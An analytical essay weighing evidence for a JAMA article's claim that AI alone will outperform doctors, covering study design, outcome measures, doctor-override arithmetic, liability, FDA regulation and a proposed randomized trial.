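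Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health-care companies, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's thesis plausible, replies in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests don't make the evidence wrong, but they are a reason to check how the authors interpret it.

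### Do scores on cases predict what happens to patients?

TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some don't support the thesis. His point about blinding is weaker, because a simulation can be blinded. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a study of MIRA, an AI that works inside a simulated hospital record, in which specialists reviewed the safety of treatment recommendations without knowing whether MIRA or a person had made them.

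The objection that the studies relied on simulation is harder to answer, and Emanuel accepts it. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he said that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He blames the missing rules on regulation, liability and payment.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji explains that research on health-care quality separates processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have adopted some process measures that turned out to have little to do with outcomes. Most studies of AI alone also measure processes. Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

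The Kenyan trial tested clinicians who used an AI, so it can't show how an AI alone would do. It may also have missed a small benefit. Suppose an AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 75 to 85 percent among 1,000 patients. Perhaps 30 of the 100 newly correct diagnoses lead to a different treatment, which prevents failure in a fifth of those cases, so six patients in 1,000 benefit. If treatment would otherwise fail in 5 percent of patients, a trial would need about 20,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A ten-point lead in diagnosis can therefore shrink to less than one point in outcomes, though it would shrink less for a disease like cancer, where treatment depends almost entirely on the right diagnosis.

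### Who gathers the facts?

In many of these studies, someone had collected the facts before the AI saw the case. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a test by Brodeur and colleagues on 76 real emergency cases. OpenAI's o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67 percent of them, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two attending doctors. But the model worked from triage notes that recorded vital signs, a basic history and a first impression of the patient.

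MIRA took its own histories, but from a second AI that played the patient and gave out only information from the real medical record. MIRA was right in 87.8 percent of 311 cases, compared with 78.1 percent for four specialists under the same conditions. The study scored answers against the diagnoses documented in the hospital's data. Those diagnoses came from the doctors who treated the patients, so the study can't show that MIRA would have been more accurate than those doctors.

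Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that an AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors sometimes get in its way. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) questions who would curate those facts, since patients usually don't know which details matter. He points to an Oxford study in which an AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written case. He expects AI to solve this problem eventually.

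Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply on the same page that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become "a bad headache". The criticism is fair, because a patient with a terrible headache doesn't have to remember a script. But a real patient may still leave out an old illness or a drug because it seems irrelevant. An AI can ask about such things, and expert physicians preferred AMIE's questioning to human doctors'. AMIE's patients were actors, though, who presumably had a clear story to tell.

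Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence on this point is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of real virtual visits, in which the AI questioned the patients itself and still outscored the physicians. They also cite the study as evidence that AI alone outperforms physicians working with AI, but it can't establish that because some of the physicians may never have seen the AI's advice. The visits were mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, as Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out. A virtual visit for a urinary infection depends far less on a physical examination than an emergency visit for stomach pain does.

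### When does a doctor who checks the AI add errors?

Emanuel told Southwick that the better an AI gets, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. The arithmetic supports him, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to overrule. Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 of an AI's answers and corrects half of the wrong ones, but also overrules some right ones. Each right answer the doctor overrules becomes an error.

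| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor can overrule before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 of 9,000 (1 in 18) |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 9,900 (1 in 198) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 9,990 (1 in 1,998) |

The invented doctor from the first section corrected 48 percent of the AI's errors but overruled about 1 in 7 of its right answers, so the team did worse than the AI alone, which was 90 percent accurate. A doctor checking an AI that is 99.9 percent accurate would have to overrule almost none of its right answers to avoid lowering its accuracy.

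The table counts every error as equally bad. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly missed emergencies, while the doctor's wrong overrulings mostly lead to an unnecessary test. If correcting one of the AI's errors is worth as much as avoiding 20 of the doctor's, the doctor checking the 99 percent accurate AI can overrule about 1 in 10 of its correct answers and still do more good than harm. The team would be much less accurate than the AI alone, but removing the doctor would hurt patients.

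A better workflow may also remove much of the loss from combining doctors and AI, though a doctor who only copies the AI adds nothing. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the first-opinion group came within two points of GPT-4 alone.

Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors' performance to get worse, because doctors who rely on AI may lose skill. They also cite chess, where AI alone had surpassed the best human–AI teams by 2017. But chess is easier than medicine for a machine working alone, since both players see the whole board and the result is known at the end of the game. Loss of skill is a more serious concern, but it also makes removing doctors risky. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down, and doctors who no longer make diagnoses would be out of practice.

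### Doctors' other work

According to Whyte, "medicine is not a collection of tasks". The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework that lists human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology among physicians' enduring responsibilities (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

Wachter makes a similar argument by analogy with doormen. Luxury buildings still employ them despite automatic doors, because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. He thinks the highest tier of care will come from physicians aided by AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike doormen, doctors make many deadly mistakes.

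Both sides can be right, because a doctor could explain a prognosis, comfort a family and examine a patient without having the final say on the diagnosis. Prasad adds that the person providing comfort needn't be a specialist. Wachter's argument is a good reason to keep doctors involved in a patient's care, but a weaker reason to have them approve each of the AI's answers. The argument is strongest for treatment decisions, where the right choice depends on what the patient wants. In the sample case from the GPT-4 management trial, the model left out the patient's preferences.

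### Who answers for the AI's mistakes?

A doctor in the loop also gives the patient someone to hold responsible. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients. In its example, a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst has to justify overriding an AI that flags it as highly suspicious. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports Price's related argument that heavy workloads and the tendency to trust automation leave clinicians little capacity to oversee AI.

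Removing the doctor doesn't settle who is liable. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. A patient harmed by standalone AI would therefore have to prove that someone was negligent, which is difficult when many companies contributed to a system that nobody can easily explain. The Law Commission plans to review this area.

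### What the rules require

US professional bodies want doctors to keep control. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. The American Medical Association distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine, in a press release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*. These are policy positions, and neither body can forbid a hospital to use an autonomous system.

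The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review AI software if it counts as a medical device. But in January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. As a result, many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could reach clinics without FDA review, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026). In August the FDA issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated.

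Regulators have already allowed AI some autonomy on narrow tasks. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions autonomously. *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors* describes a 2026 JAMA proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license AI to diagnose, recommend treatment and triage "without clinician review of each case".

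Payment rules may hold back autonomous care as much as safety rules do. The medical reference service epocrates notes that reimbursement systems have no category for care delivered without a clinician.

### A trial that would test the claim

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare doctors who oversee AI to people driving cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Testing the JAMA article's claim would require a comparable count of patient deaths, from a trial that randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the usual resources, a doctor with AI, or AI alone. The AI would have to question the patients itself and refer emergencies to a person, as UpDoc does. Assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in would record deaths, complications, missed serious illness and hospital admissions. Ranji would also measure patients'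 experience and unintended consequences.

The result would depend heavily on what the doctors with AI were given. If they got a chat window and no training, AI alone could score higher because the workflow was poor. The doctors should therefore get the best workflow available, and a fourth group could test a deferral rule.

The first trials should probably cover chronic diseases with a common, measurable outcome. If AI raised the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 50 to 60 percent, a trial would need fewer than 400 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. A trial of that size would be far too small to show whether the AI misses rare emergencies.

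Before a randomized trial, hospitals could run the AI silently. It would interview patients before their appointments and record its decisions, and doctors would see the same patients without looking at its answers. Follow-up would then show which serious illnesses the AI and the doctors had each missed. The silent test couldn't replace the trial, because it wouldn't show how patients would have fared on the AI's treatment or whether doctors would have improved its decisions.
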